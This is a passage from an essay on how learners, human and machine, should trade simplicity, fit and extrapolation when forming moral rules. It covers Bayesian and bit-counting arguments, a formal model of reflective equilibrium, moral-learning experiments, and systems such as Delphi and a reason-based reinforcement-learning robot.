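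With five answers, the line has an expected error of 0.6σ² on the sample and 1.4σ² on new answers, while the curve has no error on the sample and 2σ² on new answers. A small, noisy sample is not enough to estimate many parameters accurately, so we have a reason to prefer simple theories even if the world is not especially simple. Williamson credits Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober with arguing in 1994 that overfitting helps to justify scientists' preference for simplicity. But a model can also be too simple. If compensation should rise more steeply for large losses, a straight line will remain wrong however many answers we collect.

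Williamson thinks that philosophers overfit too. One defines knowledge, another invents a counterexample, and the first adds a condition, which provokes another counterexample. He compares this to astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition adding epicycles for each new discrepancy. Treating every counterexample as a refutation is also risky. If 40 independent verdicts each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 13%. Someone who discards any theory that conflicts with a verdict would discard the true theory about 87% of the time.

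Williamson admits that counting adjustable numbers is a crude measure of flexibility. A sine wave has three and a cubic equation has four, but a sine wave that oscillates fast enough can fit all sorts of data. Modern artificial intelligence seems to be another exception, since it predicts well despite having almost unlimited adjustable numbers. Williamson replies that such programs learn from vast amounts of mostly accurate data, and that their designers want predictions more than understanding. A program could learn to judge thought experiments as people do without showing which of those judgements are true. This is a good reply if the learner's task is to find moral truth, but it doesn't apply if the task is only to predict what people will say.

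### How much a counterexample should count

Beckstead (2013) draws similar conclusions for ethics in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*. He argues that we should trust moral intuitions less, and should be especially suspicious of those that fit the pattern of a known bias, even if we feel sure the bias isn't responsible. He also argues that we should judge a moral view by whole classes of judgements it gets right or wrong, rather than reject it because of a few counterexamples. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he bases this on Bayesian curve fitting, which he thinks applies to moral philosophy as well as science.

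In a Bayesian calculation, each theory starts with a probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the judgements. Suppose that each judgement has a probability ε of being mistaken. If one theory matches a judgement and another conflicts with it, that judgement multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by (1 − ε)/ε. This factor is 99 if 1% of judgements are mistaken, but only 4 if 20% are.

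Suppose that a simple theory starts out 1,000 times as probable as a complicated one, but conflicts with two judgements that the complicated one matches. With the 1% error rate, the two conflicts count against the simple theory by 99² = 9,801 to 1, so the complicated theory becomes more probable. With the 20% error rate, they count against it by only 16 to 1, and the simple theory remains much more probable. The calculation also supports Beckstead's advice about classes of judgements, because multiplying the factors assumes that the errors are independent. If ten verdicts all result from one bias, they may be little better evidence than one verdict.

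Attributing awkward verdicts to bias is risky, because anyone can do it to protect a favourite theory. Beckstead's thesis defends a conclusion that many people find counterintuitive, and argues that specific biases lead us to underestimate the importance of the far future. He may be right, but we need evidence of the bias that doesn't depend on the theory. Williamson sets a suitably high standard for anyone who might defend the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If they blame the counterexamples on a mental shortcut, they should say which shortcut it is, show independently that people use it, and show that it produces those verdicts. Moral theorists who dismiss a verdict as biased should have to meet the same standard.

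### Forty verdicts in bits

To trade simplicity against fit, we need to measure them in the same unit. One such unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose people have judged 40 acts permissible or impermissible, and the learner already knows which of ten candidate properties each act has. A bare list of the verdicts takes 40 bits. Alternatively, the learner can store a rule that uses k of the properties, along with a list of e exceptions. It must record which properties the rule uses, the rule's verdict on each of the 2ᵏ combinations of those properties, and which acts are exceptions. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, the cost is

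log₂ C(10, k) + 2ᵏ + log₂ C(40, e) + 8.8 bits.

The final 8.8 bits state the values of k and e, which have 11 and 41 possible values.

| Representation | Which properties | Verdicts on combinations | Which exceptions | k and e | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property, 8 exceptions | 3.3 | 2 | 26.2 | 8.8 | 40.3 |
| Two properties, 2 exceptions | 5.5 | 4 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 27.9 |
| Five properties, no exceptions | 8.0 | 32 | 0 | 8.8 | 48.8 |
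| Bare list | none | none | none | none | 40 |

The two-property rule has the shortest total description. The second property adds about 4 bits and removes nearly 17, because it explains six of the eight exceptions. Going from two properties to five adds over 30 bits and removes fewer than 10.

A perfect fit with five properties is weaker evidence for a rule than it seems. Suppose that the two exceptions are random mistakes, and that each property is present in half of the acts, independently of the others. A learner that keeps its two properties can add three of the other eight in 56 ways. On average, about five of these will separate the two mistaken verdicts from all the correct ones by chance. The learner will also have seen no acts with roughly eight of the 32 possible combinations of the five properties. If it guesses the verdicts on those, it will be wrong about nearly a fifth of new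 acts, while the two-property rule will always be right.

But the exceptions may not be mistakes. Suppose we are sure of both judgements and add a further penalty for overriding each one. The five-property rule is 20.9 bits longer than the two-property rule, so we should prefer it if the penalty is more than about 10.4 bits per judgement. Each bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability, so a penalty of that size treats a mistake about either act as about 1,400 times less likely than the original calculation did. Few verdicts on difficult dilemmas warrant that much confidence, but "do not torture children for fun" probably does.

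The learner might try to avoid the choice by keeping the two-property rule and storing each exception individually. It would then judge those two acts correctly. But if we are sure of a verdict because of what the act was like, we should be equally sure about the next act of the same kind, and the learner would apply its rule to that act and get it wrong.

The bare list takes only 40 bits and overrides no judgements, so it beats the two-property rule once the penalty exceeds about 6 bits, and it always beats the five-property rule. We still prefer the five-property rule to the list, but only because it extrapolates, giving verdicts on new acts.

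The figure of 10.4 bits also depends on the notation. Suppose we let the learner write a five-property rule as a two-property rule with exceptional combinations, and count the bits it needs to state how many properties it adds, which ones, and how many and which combinations are exceptional. The break-even penalty then falls to about 5.1 bits. The size of the vocabulary matters too, since with 100 candidate properties instead of ten, the two-property rule takes 37.9 bits and is barely shorter than the list. These numbers therefore aren't exact measures of how sure someone has to be, but they do show that exceptions are worth explaining only if they have enough in common, or if we are confident enough about them.

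### When the errors have a pattern

The second property in the example explained six verdicts and shortened the description by 12.4 bits. Suppose that this property is "the victim is a foreigner", and that the six verdicts permit treating foreigners in ways that people would condemn if the victims were neighbours. The learner has then shortened its description by learning a prejudice. A shared prejudice can take very few bits to describe, unlike random mistakes, which we have to list one by one.

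The argument from Forster and Sober is limited because the formula for squared error assumes that errors average out to zero. If people consistently award foreigners half the compensation they are due, new answers from the same people will have the same bias, so a rule that halves foreigners' compensation will pass every test against those answers. More data would only make the learner more confident in that rule. Williamson compares errors caused by universal mental shortcuts to a repeatable experiment whose design conceals a systematic error.

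Simplicity can still help if we forbid the learner to use nationality. If no other property can replace it, the six verdicts become exceptions again, and the one-property rule takes slightly more space than the list. The extra length is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether people are prejudiced or the learner needs some other property that does matter. We have to find that out in other ways, such as by asking people for their reasons or checking whether they would accept the same treatment themselves.

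### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, both principles and judgements can change, so we also have to decide how far people may depart from the judgements they started with. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a formal model of reflective equilibrium. The model has a finite pool of sentences and their negations, connected by a fixed set of arguments. The agent has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The theory's content is everything that follows from it.

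Let N be the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, and let G(x) = 1 − x². The model uses three measures:

- *Account*, A = G(a/N), measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. The total a increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply. It increases by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no commitment.
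- *Systematicity*, S = G((p − 1)/c), measures how much the theory derives from how few principles, where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in its content.
- *Faithfulness*, F = G(f/N), measures how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. The total f increases by 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, and new commitments cost nothing.

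The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F, whose weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their main examples. The agent chooses the theory with the best score given her commitments, then the commitments with the best score given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. If her current theory or commitments tie for the best score, she keeps them. Every change therefore raises the score, and since there are only finitely many states, the process must end.

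Their examples use seven abstract sentences. To see what the model does to a moral outlook, we can read the sentences as views about medicine:

1. Doctors should always do what is best for the patient's health.
2. Doctors should always respect the patient's informed wishes.
3. A doctor should urge a smoker to stop.
4. A doctor may override a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment.
5. A doctor should treat a willing patient's infection.
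6. A doctor should answer a patient truthfully even if the news will make him worse.
7. A doctor should keep a diagnosis from the family if the patient asks.

Suppose sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. A doctor starts out accepting all five specific judgements (3 to 7) but neither general principle (1 or 2). Her views are consistent, but no single principle explains them.

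In one run, she first adopts a theory with two principles, 2 and 3. She then adjusts her commitments to fit it, so she no longer thinks that she may override a refusal of treatment. Next, she removes principle 3 from her theory. Having one fewer principle raises her score by 0.55/49, or about 0.011, and leaving one commitment unexplained lowers it by 0.35/49, or about 0.007. Finally, she gives up that commitment, along with the view that she should urge smokers to stop. She now has one principle, respect for patients' wishes, and it implies everything she believes about the topic.

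The last step barely improves the total score. It raises the account term by 0.35/49 and lowers the faithfulness term by 3 × 0.10/49, so the doctor gives up her view about smokers only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If we moved 0.02 of the weight from systematicity to faithfulness, she would keep it. The first step is even less secure, because a theory consisting of sentences 1 and 7 scores the same as the one she started with, and the choice between them is random. If she had started with that theory, she would have ended up accepting only the principle about health and what follows from it.

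Beisbart and colleagues find such results plausible because the initial commitments were unsystematic and the final ones fit a simple theory. Their view is less convincing once the sentences are given concrete meanings. The doctor has learned nothing new about smokers or about refusing treatment, and many thoughtful doctors would say that both health and patients' wishes matter. The model can't reach that view here because the pool contains no principle on which both matter.

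They also ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of cases, the process reached the highest possible score, and 75% of these were *full equilibria*, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. With 500 random choices of weights, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results show that reflective equilibrium can be spelled out consistently, which critics had doubted, but they all come from the same network of only seven sentences.

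A much larger test, Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), gave weaker results. It compared the original model with three variants, using 200 randomly generated networks and 36 combinations of weights. The chapter *Full RE States* reports that in the original model, only 11.5% of the states with the highest score and 9.3% of the states in which the process ended were full equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean point out that a lower standard may be enough for someone who only wants to understand a topic better. Still, the first study's high success rates were probably due largely to its tidy network.

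Larger problems are also hard to compute. The *Summary* of their results mentions a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem that uses 25 sentences. The agent can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, so the original method would have to compare 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, sets of commitments every time the agent revised its commitments.

### How the model's measures relate to the three criteria

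Account and faithfulness are both forms of correctness. Account compares the theory with what the agent believes now, and faithfulness compares what she believes now with what she believed at the start. Measuring faithfulness separately stops her from getting a perfect fit by discarding awkward judgements. With no weight on faithfulness, the highest-scoring states consist of a single principle and its implications, whatever she originally believed. But the model treats her initial commitments as equally firm, so being sure of a judgement does not make it harder to discard. Beisbart and colleagues say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

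Systematicity measures only one part of simplicity, the number of principles. It doesn't account for how long or complicated each one is, so someone has to exclude convoluted principles and words like "grue" from the pool in advance.

Extrapolability fares worst of the three. A theory with several principles scores higher on systematicity if it implies more sentences, but every theory with a single principle gets the maximum score of 1, whatever its scope. "A doctor should treat a willing patient's infection" is therefore as systematic as "doctors should always respect the patient's informed wishes", although the first implies nothing else in the pool. Freivogel and Cacean regard this as a shortcoming and consider several alternatives, but none has all six of the properties they want in such a measure. The account measure even penalises a theory for going beyond the agent's commitments, although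 the agent can remove the penalty by accepting what the theory implies. None of the measures tests whether those implications are right, which would require holding back some judgements and seeing whether the theory predicts them.

### Who sets the weights?

Beisbart and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the weights. Perhaps reflective equilibrium requires particular weights, which we could find by seeing which give the most plausible results. Or the weights might depend on the topic, or each agent might set her own. But the weights are adjustable numbers too, so if we tune them until the results look right, we may be overfitting our opinions about a few examples. And if each agent can choose freely, two people can defend opposite conclusions by the same method.

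Testing predictions is a sensible way to choose the weights for a learner that has to predict people's judgements in similar cases. We could hold back ten of the 40 verdicts, find the best rule for the other 30 under each set of weights, and keep the weights whose rule best predicts the ten. This requires no view about which judgements are true, but ten verdicts would rarely distinguish between similar weights. If people share a prejudice, the test also favours weights that preserve it. A learner that aims at reflective judgement or moral truth would need better verdicts to test against, and we have to make moral judgements to decide which verdicts are better.

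Systematicity has the largest weight in the model, but its effect on the outcome also depends on how the measure is scaled. Going from one principle to two lowers a theory's systematicity by 1/49 if the theory implies seven sentences, and by 1/9 if it implies three. Saying that simplicity is "more important than fit" is therefore imprecise without specifying how much misfit is acceptable to avoid one extra principle.

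Even people with the same weights may not reach the same view. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) finds that the model increases agreement but does not produce a unique result, and concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) uses a different model and finds it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reaches one. This lack of convergence is a serious problem for a learner that has to act on behalf of many people, though it would not worry someone who uses the method to organise her own views.

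### When a short rule runs out

Simplicity usually helps with extrapolation, because a simple rule has less room to fit random errors. But the two can conflict. Suppose a learner has seen hundreds of verdicts about treating conscious adults, and all of them fit the rule "treat a patient if and only if he consents". Then an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient who has neither consented nor refused. Depending on how we read the rule, it either gives no verdict or forbids saving his life.

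A longer rule would do better. It might require doctors to follow the patient's present wishes, or his earlier instructions if he can't express any wishes, or to do what is best for him if he left no instructions. This rule and the short one give the same verdicts on the sample of conscious adults, so any measure that penalizes length ranks the short one higher. The additional clauses are useful only in cases that the sample leaves out.

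The arguments against overfitting assume that new cases resemble old ones, so they don't help here. If we expect the learner to apply the rule only to conscious adults, leaving out the clauses does no harm, but if it may have to apply the rule to anyone, we should include some unconscious patients in the sample, even if they are rare in practice. Where we can't get verdicts on such cases, we can at least ask in advance what each term in the rule would mean for infants, people with dementia or the dead. If a term has no meaning there, we can count it against the rule.

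Correctness can also conflict with extrapolability. Suppose the learner records which hospital each verdict came from. A separate rule for each hospital would make it more correct on the sample by matching a few odd verdicts, but it would have no rule for a hospital that opens next year. A single rule for all hospitals would cover the new one but match fewer of the old verdicts. If the hospitals differ because they treat different kinds of patient, the learner may be able to match the odd verdicts and cover the new hospital by replacing hospital names in its rules with properties that a new hospital could share.

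### Weighted sums and strict priority

We could avoid choosing weights by ranking the criteria. Under strict priority, the learner compares representations by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. For the 40 verdicts, the order determines which representation the learner chooses. Here the learner overrides exceptions, and extrapolability means only coverage, since nobody knows yet which new verdicts will be right.

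| Order of priority | What the learner stores |
|---|---|
| Correctness, then simplicity | the bare list |
| Correctness, then extrapolability | the five-property rule |
| Extrapolability, then correctness | the five-property rule |
| Simplicity first | one verdict for every act |

If the criteria are ranked in strict priority, a learner that puts simplicity first permits or forbids everything, whatever people have judged, and one that puts correctness first overfits, because one mistaken verdict can outweigh any amount of simplicity. But strict priority does stop us from trading away a judgement that matters a great deal. In a weighted sum, enough simplicity can always compensate for a terrible verdict, unless the penalty for that verdict is unlimited.

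A weighted sum can also behave like strict priority without anyone intending it. Freivogel and Cacean tested variants of the reflective equilibrium model that replace 1 − x² with 1 − x. In an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, they prove that if account has a larger weight than faithfulness, the theory fits the commitments perfectly in every highest-scoring state. If faithfulness has the larger weight, the agent keeps all her initial commitments, even if they contradict one another.

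This happens because the linear model considers each sentence separately. When the theory conflicts with an initial commitment, an agent who gives up the commitment gains αA/N and loses αF/N, so she gives it up if αA is larger and keeps it if αF is larger. Changing αA from 0.30 to 0.31 and αF from 0.31 to 0.30 can therefore turn an agent who gives up nothing into one who gives up every commitment that conflicts with her theory. The weights also affect which theory she chooses.

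In the original model, by contrast, each further mismatch adds a larger penalty than the last. The first adds 1/N² before weighting, the second 3/N² and the third 5/N², so the total is small for a few mismatches but grows quickly as they accumulate. The original paper gives no reason for the squares, as noted in the *Introduction*. Random error might justify them, since we should expect a few mismatches even if a theory is true, but a large number would suggest that it is wrong.

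This idea gives us a way to rank representations. The learner first rules out those that give no verdicts on new cases. Of the rest, it keeps those with no more mismatches than we would expect from random error, and chooses the simplest. If people are wrong about 7% of the acts, which is consistent with the reversals in the trolley experiments, we should expect about three mistakes in 40 verdicts. Two exceptions would then be unsurprising, but eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the learner would choose the two-property rule. This procedure requires an estimate of the error rate, but we don't have to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Like the other arguments from random error, it fails if the mistakes have a common cause.

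It also treats all verdicts alike. If we let no representation override the firmest judgements and applied the procedure to the rest, someone would have to decide which judgements to protect, and people have been just as sure of their prejudices as they are that torturing children is wrong. The landlord might want to protect his verdict about tenants of the religion he dislikes. If we refuse because his verdict rests on a false belief about who pays the rent, we are relying on evidence about how he became so sure, which we can't get from his confidence or the length of his principle.

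## What human and machine learners do with moral examples

Parents scold a child for a few acts and praise her for others, and from these examples she learns rules that also cover acts nobody has mentioned. She does this without being given an error rate or a table of penalties. Psychologists have studied which rule learners choose when several fit the examples, and learners don't always choose the simplest.

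### Why people learn narrow rules

Many moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. A rule against dropping litter, for example, doesn't forbid walking past litter that someone else has dropped. Psychologists call such a rule *act-based*. A rule against leaving the park littered, whoever dropped the litter, is about an outcome. The outcome rule is about as short as the act-based one and closer to utilitarianism, so it is not obvious why people so often learn act-based rules.

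One explanation for people's non-utilitarian judgements is that emotional reactions produce them, and another is that humans have an innate moral grammar. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, offers a third, that learners reason statistically from examples. This account relies on the *size principle*, which also helps to explain how children learn words.

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier comparison of two models of promise-breaking, where the model that allowed fewer patterns of verdicts gained more support from a pattern that fitted both. If |h| is the number of cases that a hypothesis h covers, and n examples all fit it, then

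P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ.

Suppose the child can violate the outcome rule about litter in twelve equally common ways, four by dropping litter and eight by leaving someone else's lying there. If her parents scold her three times, each time for dropping something, the odds in favour of the act-based rule rise by a factor of 3³ = 27, because each scolding is three times as probable under a rule with four kinds of violation as under one with twelve. If they were teaching the outcome rule, it would be a strange coincidence that they never scolded her for leaving litter. A single scolding for that would rule out the act-based rule.

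The size principle favours rules that cover few cases, which aren't necessarily short to state. A learner can prefer both narrow rules and simple ones. If she initially thinks the outcome rule is 20 times as probable because it seems simpler, it is still ahead after two scoldings, but the third puts the act-based rule slightly ahead. According to *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the principle can explain how children would read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, even from sparse and ambiguous evidence.

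The calculation assumes that parents are equally likely to react to every kind of violation. If parents scold only for actions, because they rarely notice omissions, a child will get the same three scoldings under either rule. The scoldings are then no evidence for the act-based rule, and a child who applies the size principle will draw a conclusion that her examples don't support.

People also seem to need less evidence than the size principle implies. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that participants inferred an act-based rule from one sample violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. In the litter example, one scolding shifts the odds by only 3 to 1. An innate bias towards act-based rules could explain the difference, but Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have learned an *overhypothesis*,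 a general belief about what rules are like. Most of the rules people learn are act-based, so they expect the next one to be too.

The effect can be large. Suppose a learner has met 20 rules, 18 of them act-based. A standard estimate of the chance that the next rule is act-based adds one to each count, which gives 19/22, or about 86%. One scolding for dropping litter raises this to 95%. The same scolding would bring the estimate to 75% for a learner with no previous rules, and to only 32% for one who had met 18 outcome rules and two act-based ones. The learned-expectation account therefore predicts that people's first guesses will vary with the rules they already know, whereas under a fixed innate bias they would not.

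In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives a similar account of how people come to accept a principle of liberty, which permits whatever isn't forbidden. A child who hears only prohibitions could reasonably infer that her parents have mentioned everything they object to. If they had listed the rooms she may play in, she could infer that the other rooms were forbidden. Either inference gives her a verdict on every unmentioned act, including those her parents never thought about.

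Defenders of an innate moral grammar reply that they never claimed statistical learning was logically impossible, only that it was improbable given how children develop. They also object that rules about litter are too simple a test. Ordinary moral knowledge includes self-defence, provocation, honest mistakes, negligence and the duty to rescue, and an account of how children learn act-based rules doesn't yet explain those. This is a fair objection to the theory's scope, but the size principle could still explain part of what children learn.

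In other experiments, participants had to work out an abstract moral rule from feedback on their choices. They learned the rule, and it influenced their decisions, as long as it didn't conflict with doing the most good. People therefore come to the task with expectations about the content of moral rules, as well as their form.

All of this research concerns how people extrapolate. It does not test correctness, because the experimenters decide which rule is in force and whether it is a good rule does not arise. It tests simplicity only indirectly, by showing that people will choose a narrow rule when a broader one is no harder to state.

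### Learning whom to care about

Children must also learn how much weight to give different people, such as a brother, a classmate and a stranger. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models this as learning the weights of six principles: concern for oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community.

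In the model, someone who chooses between actions compares values of the form

U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ αⱼ × (welfare of person j),

where γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself. The number αⱼ is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to person j, plus any special attachment to that person. Take a woman who puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on all people. Her sister belongs to her group, so all three of the other principles apply and α is 0.5. For an unrelated member of the group α is 0.2, and for an outsider it is 0.1. If helping costs her 10 units of welfare, she will help her sister when the benefit is above 20, the group member when it is above 50, and the outsider when it is above 100.

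The learner sees only choices like these and has to infer the weights. The choices are noisy because people in the model sometimes pick the worse option. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning the learner estimates each person's weights and the average weights of that person's group at the same time. If she has seen an outsider make only two choices, she can also use what she knows about other outsiders to estimate that person's weights.

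Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. A learner who recorded separately how much each person cared about each of the others would need 380 numbers, and would have no entry for a newcomer. With six weights per person, the learner needs only 120 numbers, and can use them to predict how everyone will treat a newcomer once she knows whose relative or fellow group member he is. The learner's estimates became steadily more accurate as she went from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000 observations. However, she mostly saw her own relatives and group, and remained very unsure about the other group's values.

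She learns from these observations what other people value, but she still has to decide what to value herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In *external alignment*, she moves her weights towards those of the people she cares about. Minimising the squared differences gives a weighted average of their weights. If she cares three times as much about her mother as about a neighbour, and her mother puts a weight of 0.4 on kin and the neighbour 0.2, she will put (3 × 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.35 on kin. This mechanism can spread a moral outlook but can't produce a new one, because an average can't lie outside the range of the weights being averaged.

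In *internal alignment*, a learner changes how much weight she gives people to fit her attachments to particular individuals. Suppose a father who gives little weight to gay people discovers that his son is gay. He loves his son more than his principles justify, and he can reduce the conflict by giving more weight to everyone. This resembles reflective equilibrium, with feelings about individuals in place of judgements about cases, and it has the same weakness that consistency can be restored in more than one way. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, the father could instead redefine the group so that it includes his son, or love his son less. Hatred of one person can also narrow someone's concern through the same process.

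In simulations, impartial principles became dominant within three generations when 25% of people in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random. At 15% the shift took many generations, and at 5% there was little change. When people formed attachments mainly to those they already dealt with, the shift took about ten generations even at 25%. Almost nothing changed without internal alignment.

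All of these results come from simulations, so they show what such a learner could do but don't establish what children do. They test correctness in a favourable setting, because the simulated people chose by the same six principles that the learner considered. Extrapolation to new people is built in and works only if those principles are the right ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much couldn't represent the variety of people's actual moral views.

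Their own model illustrates the second danger. It values outcomes by how much welfare each person ends up with, so it can't distinguish dropping litter from leaving existing litter on the ground if the park ends up equally dirty. It therefore can't represent the act-based rules that Nichols studies, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that later versions could add them.

### When people accept queue-jumping

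People who learn a rule also have to recognise its exceptions. "No cutting in line" is a convenient rule to study because it is familiar, but people haven't memorised a list of its exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 301 people about 25 reasons for going to the front of a queue. Twelve cases took place at a deli, seven outside a single bathroom and six at airport security. At the deli, one customer had dropped his spoon, another wanted to buy a second drink, and a third was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

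A strict rule would forbid all of these. A slightly longer rule would let people skip the queue unless they wanted the main service others were queueing for. That would let someone fetch a clean spoon, but it would also let a customer ask a series of questions about next week's catering order, and it would forbid the diabetic from buying sugar. Neither rule fitted the answers. If everyone had followed one of them, they would have agreed about each case, but the share who approved varied gradually across the 25 cases.

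Participants also estimated how the queue-jumper would affect various people in the queue, and how much better or worse off everyone would be if anyone in the same situation could jump the queue. The last estimate, which Awad and colleagues call *universalization*, correlated most strongly with the verdicts. They take this as evidence that people ask "what if everyone did this?" when deciding whether to make an exception. But the verdicts could also have influenced the estimates, because the same participants gave both, and someone who has already decided that a case is unacceptable may then predict worse results.

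To check for this, Awad and colleagues gave half of the participants the estimates first and the other half the verdicts first. They found no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. But each case had about 50 people in each half, so they could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, which is as large as many of the framing effects described earlier.

They then built a model in which the verdict depends on a person's estimates, which depend on the location and the reason for jumping the queue. The verdict can also depend directly on the location. The model treats each estimate as a vote for or against and goes with the majority. In a later version of the study, the team tested how well the model predicted answers they had held back, and compared it with standard machine learning methods.

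| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine (finds a boundary between "yes" and "no" answers) | 71.2% |
| 100 neural networks voting together | 71.7% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting together) | 76.5% |
| Preference model, with a support vector machine for each estimate | 78.3% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | 78.7% |
| Preference model, with a table for each estimate | 78.7% |

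The team's other reported figures imply that about 42% of the answers were "yes", so always predicting "no" would have been right about 58% of the time. The preference model does much better than that and matches the best alternative, which is impressive for a model whose steps people can follow. The comparison may make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the team chose which variables to connect by examining all of the data, including the answers later used as tests, and left the standard methods on their default settings.

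The model is also less simple than the majority vote suggests. The version with tables stores a verdict for each combination of reason, estimate and range of answers. With 25 reasons, six estimates and four ranges, that makes up to 600 entries, learned from roughly 2,500 judgements.

More importantly, it has no entry for a twenty-sixth reason. The test therefore measures correctness about familiar cases, not whether the model could judge a new excuse, which people seem to do easily. To test extrapolability, the team could leave out all the answers about the diabetic customer and see whether a model that used only the estimates could predict them.

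### Using a network to find what a simple model misses

Before 2025, the largest collection of moral examples for training machines came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made tens of millions of decisions about what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog who are crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an infant, a woman and a dog who are crossing legally.

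An obvious way to model these decisions is to give each kind of victim a value, add a few principles such as a preference for sparing those who cross legally, and predict that people will choose the option with the better total. Researchers then have to decide how many more factors to include. With so much data, the usual penalties for complexity hardly matter. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common measure, an extra adjustable parameter is worth including if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. A factor that raises it by 0.0001 per decision fails this test with 1,000 decisions, which give a total gain of 0.1, but passes easily with ten million, which give a gain of 1,000. Yet such a factor might only raise the probability assigned to a typical decision from 70% to 70.007%.

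A second difficulty is that researchers can test only the factors they have thought of. One group of psychologists addressed this by training a flexible neural network on the same decisions. The network did not depend on a list of principles, so its accuracy indicated how predictable the decisions were. The psychologists then looked for dilemmas where the network's predictions differed from the simple model's, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added that feature to the simple model. They repeated this until the simple model was about as accurate as the network.

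Comparing the simple model with the network works better than comparing it with individual answers, because a surprising answer may be a slip. If the simple model predicts a 90% chance that people will swerve and one person stays on course, there may be nothing to explain. But if the network, trained on many similar dilemmas, predicts a 40% chance, the simple model has probably missed something. The method thus uses a complicated representation to improve a simple one that people can read.

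It mainly tests correctness, on dilemmas of the same kind as those in the training data. Like other tests against people's own verdicts, this one can't distinguish a shared prejudice from a moral insight. It also doesn't show how either model would perform outside traffic accidents. A more recent network with only two layers predicted 77% of Moral Machine decisions. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much people disagree, because their disagreement limits how accurate any model can be.

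Delphi, a neural network released in 2021, covered far more of everyday life. Its developers trained it on a large collection of people's judgements about short descriptions of situations. Anyone could then type in a new description and receive a verdict. Members of the public soon found wordings that produced bad verdicts. Notoriously, it approved of committing genocide if this made everybody happy. This was probably because phrases about making people happy mostly accompanied harmless acts in its training examples, so they counted in favour of whatever came before them. In a 2025 journal article about the project, the developers concluded that such systems need explicit moral instruction as well as examples.

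Delphi gave a verdict on almost any description, which made its errors more serious because it was confident about descriptions very different from its training examples. A test set drawn from the same source as those examples would not have exposed this, because descriptions of everyday situations rarely mention genocide and happiness together.

### Corrections stored as reasons

A more recent approach stores the reasons people give when they correct a machine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated robot. The robot learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, but a separate component determines what morality requires.

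The robot has to carry a package across a bridge on a small grid. People walk about and sometimes block its way on the bridge or fall into the water. At first the robot has no moral rules and ignores someone who is drowning. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to rescue her, and it stores a default rule to rescue anyone who is in the water. It learns in the same way not to push people off the bridge. If the two rules conflict, the judge tells it which has priority. This implements Horty's idea that machines could build up an order of priority among reasons from decisions about particular cases.

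After training, the robot had learned both rules and gave priority to rescue, as the judge had taught it. Dargasz compared it with a second robot that had no separate rules and maximised a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Each robot made 1,000 test runs in each layout.

| Layout | Robot | Times it pushed someone | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | reasons | 44 | 631 of 631 |
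| Original bridge | weighted rewards | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| Dangerous shore | reasons | 17 | 536 of 537 |
| Dangerous shore | weighted rewards | 0 | 877 of 877 |
| Danger moved to a bridge, no retraining | reasons | 0 | 99 of 396 |
| Danger moved to a bridge, no retraining | weighted rewards | 7 | 61 of 791 |

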